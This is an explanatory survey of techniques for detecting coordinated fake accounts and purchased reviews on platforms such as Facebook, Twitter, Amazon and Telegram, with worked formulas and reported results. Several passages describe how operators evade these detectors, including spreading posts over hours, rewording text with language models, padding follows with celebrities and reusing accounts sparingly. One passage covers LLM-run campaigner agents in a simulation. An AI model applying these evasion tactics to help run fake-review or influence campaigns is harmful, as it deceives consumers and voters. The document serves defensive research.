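Suppose a man who sells five-star ratings controls 300 accounts and varies their timing and routines so that none looks odd by itself. When a seller pays him for 200 ratings of a phone case by Friday, 200 of his accounts have to rate it that week. When the next customer pays for ratings of a kettle, many of the same accounts have to rate that too. Two strangers might both buy the phone case, but they are unlikely to keep rating the same products at about the same time.

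Coordination means that several accounts act on the same targets in similar ways, usually at similar times. Digital DNA also compares accounts, but it discards the targets and times, which are the main evidence of coordination.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, give two reasons why attackers find coordination hard to avoid. Customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. Computers and IP addresses also cost money, so an attacker runs many accounts from a few machines and addresses. At Facebook, 450 accounts that uploaded photos advertising diet pills switched among a small set of IP addresses for a week, while 450 randomly chosen ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses.

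### SynchroTrap

The SynchroTrap system reduces each action to an account, a target and a time. Two actions match if different accounts act on the same target within a set window, such as an hour. To catch attackers who share computers, the system can use the IP address in place of the target.

SynchroTrap then calculates the Jaccard similarity of two accounts, which is the share of their actions that match:

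similarity = matches / (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

If two accounts rate five products each and match on four, their similarity is 4 / (5 + 5 − 4) = 4/6, or 0.67. If they match on only one, it is 1/9, or 0.11.

The program links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, then puts all accounts connected by a chain of links into one cluster. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three are in the same cluster even if A and C have nothing in common. This helps when an operator gives different jobs to different accounts, but a single coincidental link can also join two unrelated groups.

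This measure works poorly for accounts with short histories. If two people have each rated only one product, and they rated the same one within an hour of each other, their similarity is 1. A detector that uses this measure therefore has to ignore accounts with very few actions, which are most of the accounts on a review site.

### Avoiding most of the comparisons

Facebook had over 600 million daily users at the time, which makes about 180 quadrillion pairs of accounts. SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share a target or an IP address, one day at a time. For each pair, it stores the day's matches and the number of actions by each account. Once a week, another program adds up the daily figures. If two accounts match twice on Monday and twice on Thursday, and each acts five times in the week, the weekly program counts four matches and ten actions and calculates a similarity of 0.67 without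 going back to the logs. SynchroTrap misses matches between actions on either side of midnight, but these are rare.

Some IP addresses had more than 100,000 users a day, still too many to compare directly. For these, SynchroTrap divides the day into overlapping periods twice as long as the matching window. With a one-hour window, the periods might run from 12 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Actions at 1:50 and 2:10 can be matched because both are in the second period. Actions at 1:10 and 1:20 are both in the first and second periods, so their match could be counted twice. To prevent this, SynchroTrap ignores matches that lie entirely in the second half of a period. On 200 computers, the daily jobs took a few hours each and the weekly jobs took up to about 15 hours.

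### What SynchroTrap caught

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples to estimate its precision.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
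| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook already had other detectors for likes, follows and logins, but they had missed at least three quarters of these accounts. The high precision came partly from discarding clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. That cutoff would have excluded a seller with 50 accounts, as well as the Amazon campaigns of five to ten reviews that Kaghazgaran and colleagues found. Cao and colleagues had no way to measure recall.

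Many of the accounts belonged to real people. Among those checked for installing apps, attackers had taken over 43 per cent with malicious software and 21 per cent by tricking the owners, while 29 per cent were fake. The published percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been very small. Facebook cancelled only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group, to preserve the owners' genuine likes.

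An attacker could evade SynchroTrap by spreading out the work so that no two accounts match often. The researchers prove that this limits how many accounts can act on one target, but in their example of one-hour windows over a week, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to offer any practical protection. The customer's deadline offers better protection, because an operator who must deliver 200 ratings by Friday can't spread them over a year.

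### CatchSync and the use of cover

Researchers outside a platform often can't see exactly when accounts acted. *CatchSync* (2014), by Jiang, Cui and colleagues, used only the lists of who followed whom to look for fake followers on Twitter and the Chinese network Tencent Weibo. On Twitter, it found 3 million accounts that each followed exactly 20 users from the same group.

CatchSync places each followed account on a grid according to its number of followers and an authority score, which depends on who those followers are. It treats accounts in the same square as alike. Accounts with bought followers tend to land in unusual squares, because they have many followers but little authority.

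For each follower, the program then calculates two measures:

- Synchronicity is the chance that two random picks from the accounts it follows are in the same square.
- Normality is the chance that one of the accounts it follows is in the same square as a random account from the whole network.

CatchSync flags accounts whose synchronicity is unusually high for their normality. If a fake follower's 20 targets all fall in one square holding 0.1 per cent of the network, its synchronicity is 1 and its normality is 0.001. If a real user's 20 targets are spread evenly over four squares, their synchronicity is 4 × (5/20)² = 0.25. Someone who follows only ordinary friends may also have high synchronicity, but their normality will be high too.

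A fake follower can disguise itself by also following celebrities. If ten of its 20 targets are customers in one square and the other ten are celebrities in ten different squares, its synchronicity drops from 1 to about 0.28. Jiang and colleagues tested such disguises by adding 31,000 fake followers to an artificial network of 3 million accounts. Accuracy was 95.6 per cent without a disguise, 88.5 per cent when a tenth of the targets were popular accounts, and 79.2 per cent when half were. Following random ordinary users instead was about as effective, with accuracy of 91.0 and 76.4 per cent at the same proportions. These figures are better evidence of how disguises affect detection than of how good the detector is. Only 1 per cent of the accounts were fake, so if accuracy was measured across all accounts, flagging none of them would have been 99 per cent accurate.

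The evidence from real accounts is also mixed. Volunteers examined 1,000 Twitter accounts, half of which CatchSync had flagged, and judged only 173 suspicious. Even if CatchSync had flagged all 173, its precision on this sample would be about 35 per cent. However, the volunteers judged each profile separately, so they may have missed accounts that look suspicious only as a group.

### Linking accounts through any shared trace

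SynchroTrap and CatchSync each look for particular kinds of similarity. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a more general method:

1. Choose a trace that independent people would seldom share, such as a set of links, images or posting times, or an order of hashtags.
2. Connect each account to the traces it left, giving less weight to common ones.
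3. Link accounts that share traces, with stronger links for greater similarity.
4. Keep only the strongest links and look for groups of connected accounts.

A common way to reduce the influence of popular traces is to weight each trace by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of accounts divided by the number that share the trace. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that 5,000 of them shared gets a weight of log₂ 2 = 1, while one that only ten shared gets log₂ 1,000, or about 10. Sharing the same obscure post therefore raises the measured similarity of two accounts much more than sharing the day's biggest story.

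One case study used images from tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Twitter gave every uploaded image a new address, so the researchers compared the images' colours instead, which also matched slightly cropped or brightened copies. They ignored accounts with fewer than five image tweets and kept the strongest 1 per cent of links between accounts. Of 2,945 accounts, 315 fell into three suspicious groups, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

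Another case study, of the 2018 American elections, linked accounts that used exactly the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The researchers reasoned that someone who used a language model to reword posts would probably keep the hashtags. They found 1,809 coordinated accounts. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence.

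The app's posts were automated and coordinated, but its users may well have been real people who agreed with what it posted. Coordinated accounts also often look human when examined individually. Pacheco and colleagues ran an ordinary bot detector on the accounts from three of their case studies, and in two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts got low scores, meaning they resembled human accounts.

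### Fans, activists and staff

The main objection to all these methods is that genuine people also coordinate. Fans share a singer's new video within minutes, activists agree on a hashtag, and a company asks its staff to like an announcement. In *Online Synchronization, the Synchronized Action Framework and Case Studies*, Ng and Magelinski (2022) looked for accounts that took the same action within five minutes of each other. They found that 12 accounts belonging to the Australian broadcaster 7News had shared the same message a total of 180 times, with identical timestamps. They also warn that police and governments could use such tools against activists and minorities. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that people may even act together without any plan.

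Detection methods can avoid flagging some genuine users who act alike by looking for similarities that are both rare and repeated. Sharing a singer's video then counts for little if thousands of accounts have shared it. This helps less with a small campaign group whose 30 members all share the same obscure petition.

Repeated matches between accounts give a detector more evidence. If two strangers had a one in ten chance of matching on any post, they would match on five in a row only once in 100,000 times. But fans who get an alert for each new post do not act independently, so this calculation can make them look far more suspicious than they are.

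Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, measured how much the reuse of accounts helps detection. Their method first checks whether a set of outcomes, such as a product's star ratings, differs from the expected pattern by more than chance, without considering which accounts produced them. It then assigns that evidence to the accounts involved. When the researchers spread the same manipulated events across many accounts, the AUC was 0.500, no better than guessing. It rose to 0.797 as they reused accounts more often. The method therefore has difficulty detecting an operator who uses a new account for every few ratings.

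### What counts as chance

To decide whether a similarity is suspicious, researchers need to know how similar accounts would be without coordination. One way to estimate this is to compare suspected accounts with ordinary accounts that discuss the same topics. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that thirteen states had coordinated their propaganda on Twitter. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) repeated the investigation with ordinary accounts for comparison and found no significant evidence of coordination in 197 tests on pairs of states. For example, accounts from Qatar had seemed close to those from the Egyptian and Emirati campaign, but ordinary users who discussed the same subjects showed similar patterns.

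The comparison can also use a model of how closely accounts would match by chance. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simply adjusts for how much each account posts, while *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) estimates the probability that two accounts' timing matches by chance. It measures the average time between their actions on the same item, then recalculates that average for 100 sets of randomly redrawn times. If four of the redrawn averages are at least as short as the real one, the probability of so close a match by chance is about (4 + 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.05. It then combines the probabilities for all the items the two accounts share.

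The result depends on what stays fixed when the times are redrawn. The researchers tried four ways of redrawing them on 26 known influence campaigns, using seven kinds of action, such as sharing links and reposting.

| What the redrawn times preserve | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| The period covered by that kind of action | 0.36 |
| The account's own active period | 0.40 |
| The account's active dates and usual hours | 0.24 |
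| When people in general acted on the item | 0.18 |

The last version is the least likely to wrongly flag fans who all react to a new video, but it also misses much of the real coordination. The second version did best. Its median F1 for reposts of the same post was 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. However, the researchers had given their program the number of campaign accounts to look for.

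The data collection method may also have made the test easier. The ordinary accounts had at most 100 posts each, from dates when they used a campaign's hashtags, so their records often covered a short period. Two posts a minute apart look less surprising in a short record than in a long one, so the detector may have partly learned which accounts had short records.

Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how strong coordination must be for a detector to find it. They score each pair as −ln p − 1, where p is the combined probability, so independent accounts average 0. One fast method can find a group of k accounts among n if its average score exceeds

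√n / (k − 1)

To be detected among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1 (a p of about 0.14), while a group of 11 needs an average score of 10 (a p of about 1 in 60,000). Small groups are therefore much harder to find, even when their members coordinate just as closely.

A tight cluster is not enough evidence by itself. With the version that kept accounts' usual hours, 51 combinations of campaign and action were impossible to detect under the theory. A search program still found a group denser than expected by chance in 47 of them, but its median F1 was 0, so it had typically found the wrong accounts.

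### Coordinated accounts that use language models

Some operators of coordinated accounts currently make little effort to hide the coordination. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) draws on 495 million posts by 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X between May 2024 and March 2026. Language models could make such networks less uniform, and *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that accounts with varied posting rhythms could evade detectors that look for synchronized activity.

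*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accounts run by language models would coordinate without being told how. The simulated social network had 40 ordinary users and ten campaigners, all run by language models. The campaigners had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal; in another they also knew who their teammates were; and in a third they discussed and voted on tactics.

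The posts that campaigners reshared had an average similarity of 0.28 when the campaigners knew only the goal, 0.31 when they knew their teammates and 0.35 when they voted, compared with 0.11 for ordinary users. Knowing their teammates also raised the proportion of their reshares that went to fellow campaigners from 82 to 96 per cent. A detector could look for both patterns, but nobody had told these campaigners to avoid detection.

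Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested less obvious campaigns on the messaging service Telegram. They took real posts from up to 195 public channels and added 5, 10 or 20 fake channels whose posts came from a language model. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most versions, four that promoted an invented story.

| What the detector looks for | AUC on an obvious campaign | Change by the operator | AUC after the change |
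|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Reword every post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | Leave out the link | No better than guessing |
| Posts within the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 | Post one vague claim a day | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three changes take the operator almost no effort. Similarity of meaning, a content signal, weakened least and even matched posts in English with posts in Russian. Its AUC was 0.87 to 0.94, but it was not much use for finding the quiet campaigns, because genuine channels that repeat the same news agencies also resemble one another. On average, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels was fake.

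Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80 per cent of the fake channels in the hardest version also flagged 16.6 per cent of genuine ones. The errors affected 30 per cent of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels.

The researchers repeated the test in a simulation where language models also wrote the ordinary channels' posts. Even the detector based on meaning had an AUC of only about 0.6, because the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. Some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of them. On a real platform, those could be people the campaign had persuaded. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that distinguishing them from the campaign's own accounts will require other evidence, such as the accounts' histories and who influenced whom.

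## Linking accounts through the products they review

A shop can draw its ratings as a network, with a dot for each account, a dot for each product and a line from account to product for each rating. Two accounts that rated the same product are two steps apart. Building the network requires only a list of who rated what, which many sites show publicly, whereas methods that group accounts by when they act need precise times.

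In their survey *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) argue that a fake account can invent its profile and posts but has little control over its place in a social network, because other people decide whether to accept its friend requests. A review bot has more control, because it can link itself to any product by rating it, without anyone's approval. But it can't make honest customers rate the products it is paid to promote, and it can't promote those products without linking its account to them.

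### Scores that depend on one another

A one-star rating of an excellent kettle looks suspicious, but a shop judges the kettle's quality mainly from its ratings, some of which may be fake. *FairJudge* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) addresses this circular problem by calculating three scores together. It first rescales the ratings so that one star is −1, three is 0 and five is +1.

- An account's fairness, from 0 to 1, is the average reliability of its ratings.
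- A product's goodness, from −1 to 1, is the average of its ratings after the program multiplies each by its reliability.
- A rating's reliability, from 0 to 1, depends on the fairness F of the account and on how close the rating is to the product's goodness G:

reliability = ½ × (F + 1 − |rating − G| / 2)

Suppose Dina and Emil each give a kettle five stars and a lamp one star, while Finn gives the kettle one star and the lamp five. All the scores start at 1. The kettle's goodness becomes (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, and the lamp's becomes −0.33. Dina's rating of the kettle is 0.67 away from the kettle's goodness, so the rating's reliability is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.33) = 0.83. Finn's rating is 1.33 away, so its reliability is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.67) = 0.67. Their lamp ratings have the same reliabilities, so Dina and Emil end the round with a fairness of 0.83 and Finn with 0.67. The next round starts from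 these scores.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle's goodness | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lamp's goodness | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Dina's and Emil's fairness | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Finn's fairness | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the scores always converge and that, after t rounds, an account's fairness is within (3/4)ᵗ of its final value. Twenty rounds therefore bring it within about 0.003.

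The numbers in this example would be the same if Dina and Emil were bots and Finn were the only real customer. FairJudge measures agreement with the majority, so it works best when most of a product's ratings are honest. A seller who buys 30 ratings for a new product with three genuine ones can make the genuine customers look unfair, at least until they have rated other products.

Like BIRDNEST, FairJudge starts each account with some imaginary ratings, so an account's fairness stays near 0.5 until it has rated more products. It adds BIRDNEST's score for the time gaps between the account's ratings in the same way, so unnatural timing also lowers fairness. The best weights for these additions aren't known in advance, so the researchers ran 1,296 combinations and either averaged the results or trained a classifier on labelled accounts to learn which combinations to rely on.

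With labels, FairJudge had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.91 on five rating networks. Some of the labels are rough. In the Amazon collection, an account counted as "untrustworthy" if fewer than a quarter of the votes on its reviews called them helpful, which may only show that readers disliked the reviews. Without labels, FairJudge ranked unfair accounts much better than BIRDNEST on four of the networks but clearly worse on the fifth, Flipkart, where its average precision was 57 per cent against BIRDNEST's 86 per cent.

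Flipkart's investigators checked the 100 accounts that FairJudge scored as least fair and judged 80 of them fraudulent. This is good evidence that the top of FairJudge's ranking is accurate, but 84 per cent of BIRDNEST's top 250 were also fraudulent, so analysing the network brought no obvious gain there. It was more useful in a trust network of Bitcoin users, where FairJudge found a ring of 40 accounts that all rated one another highly and belonged to one person. The least fair account of all had given 3,500 identical ratings, nearly all 15 seconds apart.

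### Searching for dense blocks

When an operator reuses accounts for many customers, those accounts and products form a block with far more lines between them than usual. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, search for such blocks without asking whether the ratings are high or low. They define the density of a group as

density = total weight of the ratings inside the group / number of accounts and products in it

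Suppose for now that every rating has a weight of 1. If 50 bots all rate the same 20 products, the density is 1,000/70, or about 14. If 50 ordinary customers gave those products 100 ratings in total, the density would be about 1.4. The percentage of possible ratings that were made would be a worse measure, because a single account and the one product it rated would score 100 per cent.

No computer could check every possible group in a large network. FRAUDAR starts with all the accounts and products, removes the account or product that contributes the least weight, recalculates, and repeats until nothing is left. It then returns the densest group that remained at any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group is at least half as dense as the densest one in the network.

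Bots can try to hide by also rating best-sellers, a tactic that sharply reduced CatchSync's accuracy. It does much less against FRAUDAR, because those extra ratings fall outside the block and leave its density unchanged. The search could still mistake a cluster of best-sellers and their many buyers for fraud, so FRAUDAR discounts links to popular products. A rating of a product with d ratings has a weight of

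1 / log(d + 5)

With natural logarithms, a rating has a weight of 0.33 if the product has 15 ratings and 0.11 if it has 10,000. The discount has to depend on how many ratings the product has received, not how many the account has given. If ratings from busy accounts counted for less, an operator could make each bot's paid ratings look harmless by having it rate hundreds of other products.

To test this, the researchers added 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products to a sample of Amazon reviews from 2,000 accounts. They tried the attack with no disguise, with extra ratings of random products, with extra ratings of popular products, and with hijacked accounts that had real histories. FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95 in all four cases, as long as each fake account rated at least eight (4 per cent) of the fake products. An earlier method, SpokEn, reached 0.9 only when the attack was undisguised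 and the fake accounts rated a larger share of the fake products.

In a 2009 copy of Twitter with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that had made 68 per cent of all possible follows to a group of 4,313 accounts. People who did not know which accounts FRAUDAR had picked examined a sample. They classed 57 per cent of the followers and 40 per cent of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25 per cent of other accounts with similar follower counts. They also found that 41 per cent of the sampled followers had tweeted links to two services that sell followers, which almost nobody in the comparison groups had done. The pattern of follows was clearly abnormal, although many of the accounts showed no sign of fraud in their profiles or tweets.

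Like the methods based on timing, FRAUDAR can mistake a small group of fans for bots, because the discount doesn't help if the fans all review the same obscure novels. It can also miss an operator who uses each account for only one rating, because 200 new accounts that rate one phone case have a density of just under 1.

### Networks that learn from neighbours

FairJudge and FRAUDAR follow formulas that researchers chose. A graph neural network learns from labelled examples how an account's connections should affect its score. It works in rounds:

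1. Each account and product starts with a vector, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. For each account, the program combines the vectors of the products it rated, for example by averaging them.
3. It merges the result with the account's own vector, using weights learned in training, to make a new vector.
4. It updates the products from the accounts that rated them in the same way, and then repeats the process.

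In a simple case, each vector is a single number, and a higher number means more suspicious. A new account starts at 0.1 and has rated three products scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.8. If the learned weights on the account's own number and the product average are one half each, the account moves to 0.45. After one round, the account's vector reflects the products it rated, and after two it also reflects the other accounts that rated them. This can make an honest customer look suspicious if they happen to have bought several products from a seller that pays for ratings.

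*Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system at Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, which had over a billion items for sale from more than ten million users. Most comments there come before a purchase, when people ask about an item's condition or price. Spammers post advertisements among them, such as an offer of a cheaper phone with a request to continue on the chat app WeChat. They constantly reword these advertisements and misspell the giveaway words, writing "vx" or "wx" for "WeChat".

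In Xianyu's network, each comment is a line between an account and an item. Accounts, items and comments each have a vector, and a comment's vector is initially based on its text. In every round, the model updates each comment's vector from those of its account and item, and updates each account's and item's vector from those of its comments, giving more weight to the most important comments. If an item has too many comments to process, the model uses those posted closest in time to the one being checked. A second network links comments to one another, so the model can also compare a comment with others across the site. A final classifier uses all of these vectors to decide whether the comment is spam.

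The system checks millions of comments a day. Li and colleagues report that it found much more spam than their earlier model, which used the text and the details of the account and item but not the network. This is fair evidence that the links helped. However, the network supplements the text rather than replacing it, and the system looks for advertising, which is easier for people to label than dishonest opinions.

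Xianyu's model uses the network as it currently stands, and a patient operator can make an account's connections look normal before using it. *Dynamicity-aware Social Bot Detection with Dynamic Graph Transformers*, by He, Yang and colleagues (2024), presents BotDGT, which analyses how the connections developed over time. It divides a social network's history into snapshots taken at regular intervals. In each snapshot, a graph neural network updates each account's vector using those of its neighbours. A second stage then processes the account's vectors in order, combining each with earlier ones but not later ones. If an account followed 400 strangers in March and has a believable circle of friends by December, its March connections are still part of the model's input.

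BotDGT also receives two measures for every snapshot. The first, the clustering coefficient, is the share of pairs among an account's neighbours that are themselves linked. An account with five neighbours has ten such pairs, so if six are linked the coefficient is 0.6. The second is the share of followed accounts that follow back, which might be 30 out of 40 for a person and 20 out of 400 for a bot. Both tend to be low for bots that follow people at random. On two collections of Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22, BotDGT had higher accuracy, recall and F1 than leading methods that used only the latest state of the network. A review site could take similar snapshots, but an account with two reviews will look nearly the same in all of them.

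### How sellers recruit paid reviewers

An accurate test for automation will classify a paid reviewer as human, even though the review is dishonest. The network of ratings can help here because none of the methods above depends on whether software posted the rating.

Much of the trade in Amazon reviews has taken place in private Facebook groups. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) followed about 23 of these groups a day between March and October 2020. On average, each group had 16,000 members and received 568 requests a day from sellers. A seller posts a picture of the product and agrees the details with a volunteer by private message. The volunteer buys the product on Amazon and posts a realistic five-star review. The seller then refunds the price, tax and fees through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission.

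All the requests the researchers saw were for positive reviews. To buy negative reviews of a rival's product, a seller would have to pay for the product, and all the rival's other competitors would share any benefit. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that sellers of a wide range of products buy reviews. The trade continues, and Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

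### Products that share reviewers

Because sellers advertised openly in the groups, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues could identify products whose sellers bought reviews without guessing from the reviews. Assistants picked requests at random every week from October 2019 to June 2020, which produced about 1,500 products. For comparison, the researchers added 2,714 competing products that appeared most often in the same search results around the date of a product's first request.

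They then drew a network of products only, linking two products if the same person had reviewed both. Millions of customers review ordinary products, so two of them seldom have reviewers in common. Products whose sellers buy reviews share many reviewers because the reviews come from a much smaller pool of people. The feature that best identified these products, along with eigenvector centrality, was an unusually high clustering coefficient. Twitter bots have a low one because they pick strangers at random, whereas these products all draw on the same reviewers. Eigenvector centrality is high when a product shares reviewers with products that themselves share many reviewers.

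The researchers trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the products and tested them on the rest.

| Evidence used | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Text of the reviews | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| Everything | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

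The network features identified far more of the products with purchased reviews than the text features did, and the two best network features alone had an AUC of 0.879. But the network features also wrongly flagged more than twice as many products. Over a third of the products in this test had purchased reviews. If only one in 20 did, about 21 per cent of the network features' flags would be correct, compared with 29 per cent for the text features, although a platform could change these figures by moving either threshold. The products known to have purchased reviews also came from the same set of Facebook groups, so they probably shared more reviewers than products from many unconnected brokers would.

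The better argument for using the network is that it is hard to fake. A seller can easily ask reviewers to vary their wording or wait a week before posting. To look normal in the network, the seller would need reviewers who don't work for other sellers, and the market lacks such people.

Amazon has no list of products with bought reviews to train on, so the researchers also tried a method that needs no labels. They took all the reviews in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category, about 11 million for 65,000 products, and sorted the products into 20 clusters by their network features and metadata. Two clusters with 3.4 per cent of the products held about 70 per cent of those suspected of having bought reviews. However, the researchers had identified the suspected products with their own classifier, which relies heavily on the same network features, so this result is less independent than the first.

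A follow-up, *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, has better outside evidence. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data and identified 92.2 per cent of the recruited reviewers they had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products they had also seen in the Facebook groups. They estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases in the 2023 Amazon data belongs to a structure that looks like coordinated recruitment. Sellers didn't necessarily pay for all of these reviews, since a recruited reviewer also buys things for personal use, and an honest customer can review a product during a campaign.

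### AI-written text and human posters in Singapore

According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), Singapore's competition watchdog alleged on 30 September 2026 that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews. The provider allegedly paid reviewers through the messaging app Telegram to post them. The businesses also got a dashboard to help them manage their ratings.

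The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026) adds that the provider ran two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, and began selling reviews in or before 2023. Businesses could buy packages of reviews that would appear at intervals on Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot. The provider admitted generating the text, recruiting and paying the reviewers, and taking steps to make the reviews look authentic. Of the first 47 businesses investigated, 45 admitted buying reviews and agreed to remove them and apologise publicly for six months. The other two refused the watchdog's terms, and investigations continue.

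Such reviews are cheap. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found that six businesses, including a law firm and a funeral home, had used two suppliers of fake reviews. Rahman's *Inside Singapore’s fake review trade* (2026) found listings offering only S$1 to S$2 per review.

A provider that uses human posters, varies the text by machine and spaces out the reviews weakens most of the evidence from visits, wording and timing. But it still has to find people to post, and if it uses the same people for several clients, those clients will share reviewers.

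Suppose a provider sells ten reviews to each of 100 businesses and picks the reviewers at random from a pool of 50 people. Any two of the businesses will share 10 × 10 / 50 = 2 reviewers on average. It would be odd for a funeral home and a tuition agency to have two reviewers in common out of ten, and much odder for every pair among 100 businesses to do so. With a pool of 1,000 people, the average falls to 0.1 per pair, and most pairs share nobody. But 100 businesses make 4,950 pairs, so they would have about 495 overlaps in total. If the reviewers came independently from a million residents, the expected total would be less than one.

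A platform could notice 495 overlaps only if it compared the right 100 businesses. It also sees only the reviews on its own site, and this provider sold reviews for six sites. Honest reviewers create overlaps too, because people who live on the same street review the same café, dentist and hairdresser. Links between businesses that are far apart and have little else in common are therefore stronger evidence than links between neighbouring businesses.

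## Running detectors over billions of accounts and events

The largest platforms have far too many businesses and accounts to compare them all, even when they don't know which 100 businesses to compare. They also have to check new activity as it arrives.

### How much there is to check

In 2020, Noorshams and colleagues wrote that Facebook had trillions of interactions a day. A year later, Xu and colleagues, also at Facebook, reported tens of billions of daily actions. Facebook's activity did not fall that much in a year, so the two figures must be counts of different things, though neither paper defines its unit. A message to a group of 200 people, for instance, might be one action but 200 interactions.

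In March 2026, Meta said that people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, or at least two billion a day. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* page showed in early 2025 that YouTube had removed 1.25 billion comments in a single quarter, about 160 every second. About 82 per cent of them were spam or scams. The total includes comments that YouTube held back as likely spam and that the video's owner never approved.

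### Why a platform can't compare every pair

A group of n accounts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a billion accounts make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Comparing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 16 years. Doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

SynchroTrap avoids most of this work by comparing only accounts that share a target or an IP address. A cheaper approach is to compare no accounts at all and look for an odd mix of accounts at each target. He and Loh (2026), in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, describe such a method at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in South-East Asia. It starts with a signal too weak to act on alone, such as a phone whose owner has removed the maker's restrictions. If a share p of all customers have such phones, and k of a shop's n customers do, the shop's score is roughly

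z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Suppose 2 per cent of all customers have such a phone. In a shop with 400 customers, about 8 should have one, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If 120 do, the shop's score is (120 − 8)/2.8 = 40, which is far beyond chance. He and Loh also pull the figures for shops with few customers towards the average, so that two odd customers out of three don't set off an alarm.

The program reads each link between a customer and a shop once, so its running time grows with the number of links. If a billion accounts have 100 links each, there are 10¹¹ links and about five million times as many pairs of accounts.

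He and Loh replayed a past case of promotion abuse. Flagging everyone with the weak signal had a precision of only 16 per cent. Flagging only those who used shops with a score above 10 raised precision above 91 per cent, and recall was still over 99 per cent. Recall cannot exceed the share of abusers who have the signal. Almost all the known abusers had it in this case, but in a second case, of credit-card fraud, only 55.9 per cent did. To use this method against bots, a shop would calculate the score for each product, and would need an easily obtained signal that most of an operator's accounts share.

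### From quick checks to slow ones

Platforms have many other checks that take too much computing power to run on every action, so they usually work in stages. They run lighter checks on everything and more demanding ones later, less often or on fewer accounts.

| Stage | When it gives a verdict | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at sign-up and posting | At once or within moments | New tricks, and activity just under a limit |
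| Fast model on recent events | Within a fraction of a second | Groups whose members each act normally |
| Network model in the background | Hours or days later | Accounts with few links |
| Human review | Often days later | Whatever the earlier stages don't pass on |

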